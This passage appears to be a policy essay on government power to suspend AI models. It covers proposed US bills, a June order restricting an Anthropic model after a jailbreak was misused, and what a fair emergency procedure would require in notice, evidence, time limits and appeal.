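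The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, could slow repairs. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Each review could take 30 days, with a possible 30 more. If retraining a model to close a jailbreak counted as a substantial modification, users would have to wait for the repaired version during the review. An exception for urgent safety fixes would avoid this delay.

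None of these bills is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the White House's September accord is voluntary. The accord leaves repairs to each company's board committee, and published descriptions of it mention no repair deadline and no government power to suspend a model if a repair fails.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June probably constrains Anthropic more than the accord does, because he can still reimpose the licence requirement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal if he does. The firm represented Legion and so isn't neutral, but the passage it quotes supports this reading. Customers are in an even weaker position, because they had no say when the controls were imposed or lifted. The firm now advises companies to provide for sudden government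 suspensions in their contracts.

### What a fair procedure needs in an emergency

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein recounts that, days before the June order, Amodei published an essay calling for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. A company facing suspension has an obvious interest in such safeguards, but officials also have reason to want them, since they are less likely to shut down the wrong model if someone has to record the reasons.

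The usual objection is that emergencies leave no time. Suppose officials learn at noon that criminals are using a jailbreak of a hosted model to break into hospitals, and they want the model offline by two o'clock. They could still do a good deal:

| Element | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call to the developer's security team | A warning to customers within hours |
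| Reasons | A paragraph on the danger and the legal ground | A full technical finding |
| Evidence | The prompt, or the accounts and times involved | Tests of variants |
| Chance to respond | An hour to block the technique or pause the model | A hearing within days |
| Equal treatment | Nothing | The same tests on comparable models |
| Time limit | An expiry date | A decision on renewal |
| Appeal | Nothing | Review by a judge |

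Nearly everything in the middle column takes minutes. Anthropic says that in June it got a call and 90 minutes to respond, which were the parts that took the government time. It did not get a written account of the danger or an expiry date, though providing them would have taken almost no time.

#### Evidence and a chance to respond

Officials can show secret evidence to the developer's cleared employees, and later to a judge in private. Only the hour to respond might be impossible in a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets the Secretary skip the notice, but the Secretary must explain in writing why the danger was too imminent to give notice and serve the explanation with the order. Having to sign that explanation should discourage officials from claiming an emergency without good reason.

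Someone other than the official who issued the order should hear the developer's response. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement. One person has to be able to decide in the first hours, but the law could make renewal of the order depend on a written finding by testers whom the Secretary doesn't control. The bill would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and would require those organisations to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Because the developers would hire these organisations, a second opinion from a government tester would still be worth having.

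#### Equal treatment

Treating rivals equally means giving their models the same test, and the results may differ. Officials who believe one model is far more capable can reasonably suspend it first. They can't test six companies' products before acting on an ongoing attack, but they can test them in the following week. If a rival's model is as capable and fails in the same way, they should restrict both or neither.

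The June order did badly by this measure. EFF complained that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no controls, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose any. The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners makes it harder to argue that officials cared only about Anthropic. But that was a request made before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had released its model. If the government had published both models' results on the same tests, or at least shown them to Congress, people could judge whether the difference was fair.

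#### Time limits and appeal

A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days, unless there is good cause to extend it. That would be a better rule than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, since testers can learn a lot about a hosted model in two weeks. The government would lose little, because if the danger is real, officials should have no trouble showing it by then.

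A judge hearing an appeal can check whether officials had evidence, whether that evidence concerned the suspended model, and whether a narrower order would clearly have been enough. The judge need not decide how dangerous the jailbreak is, a question judges are poorly equipped to answer. A judge could have seen within a day or two that the June order kept Anthropic's own foreign engineers from working on the repair.

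An appeal does little good if the court dismisses the case once the suspension ends. Federal courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over, if it could easily recur and would always end before a court could rule. Because Legion withdrew, nobody knows whether they would have done so here. Congress could avoid the problem by giving developers and their customers a right to compensation when officials suspend a model without adequate evidence, because courts can still decide a claim for money after the suspension ends.
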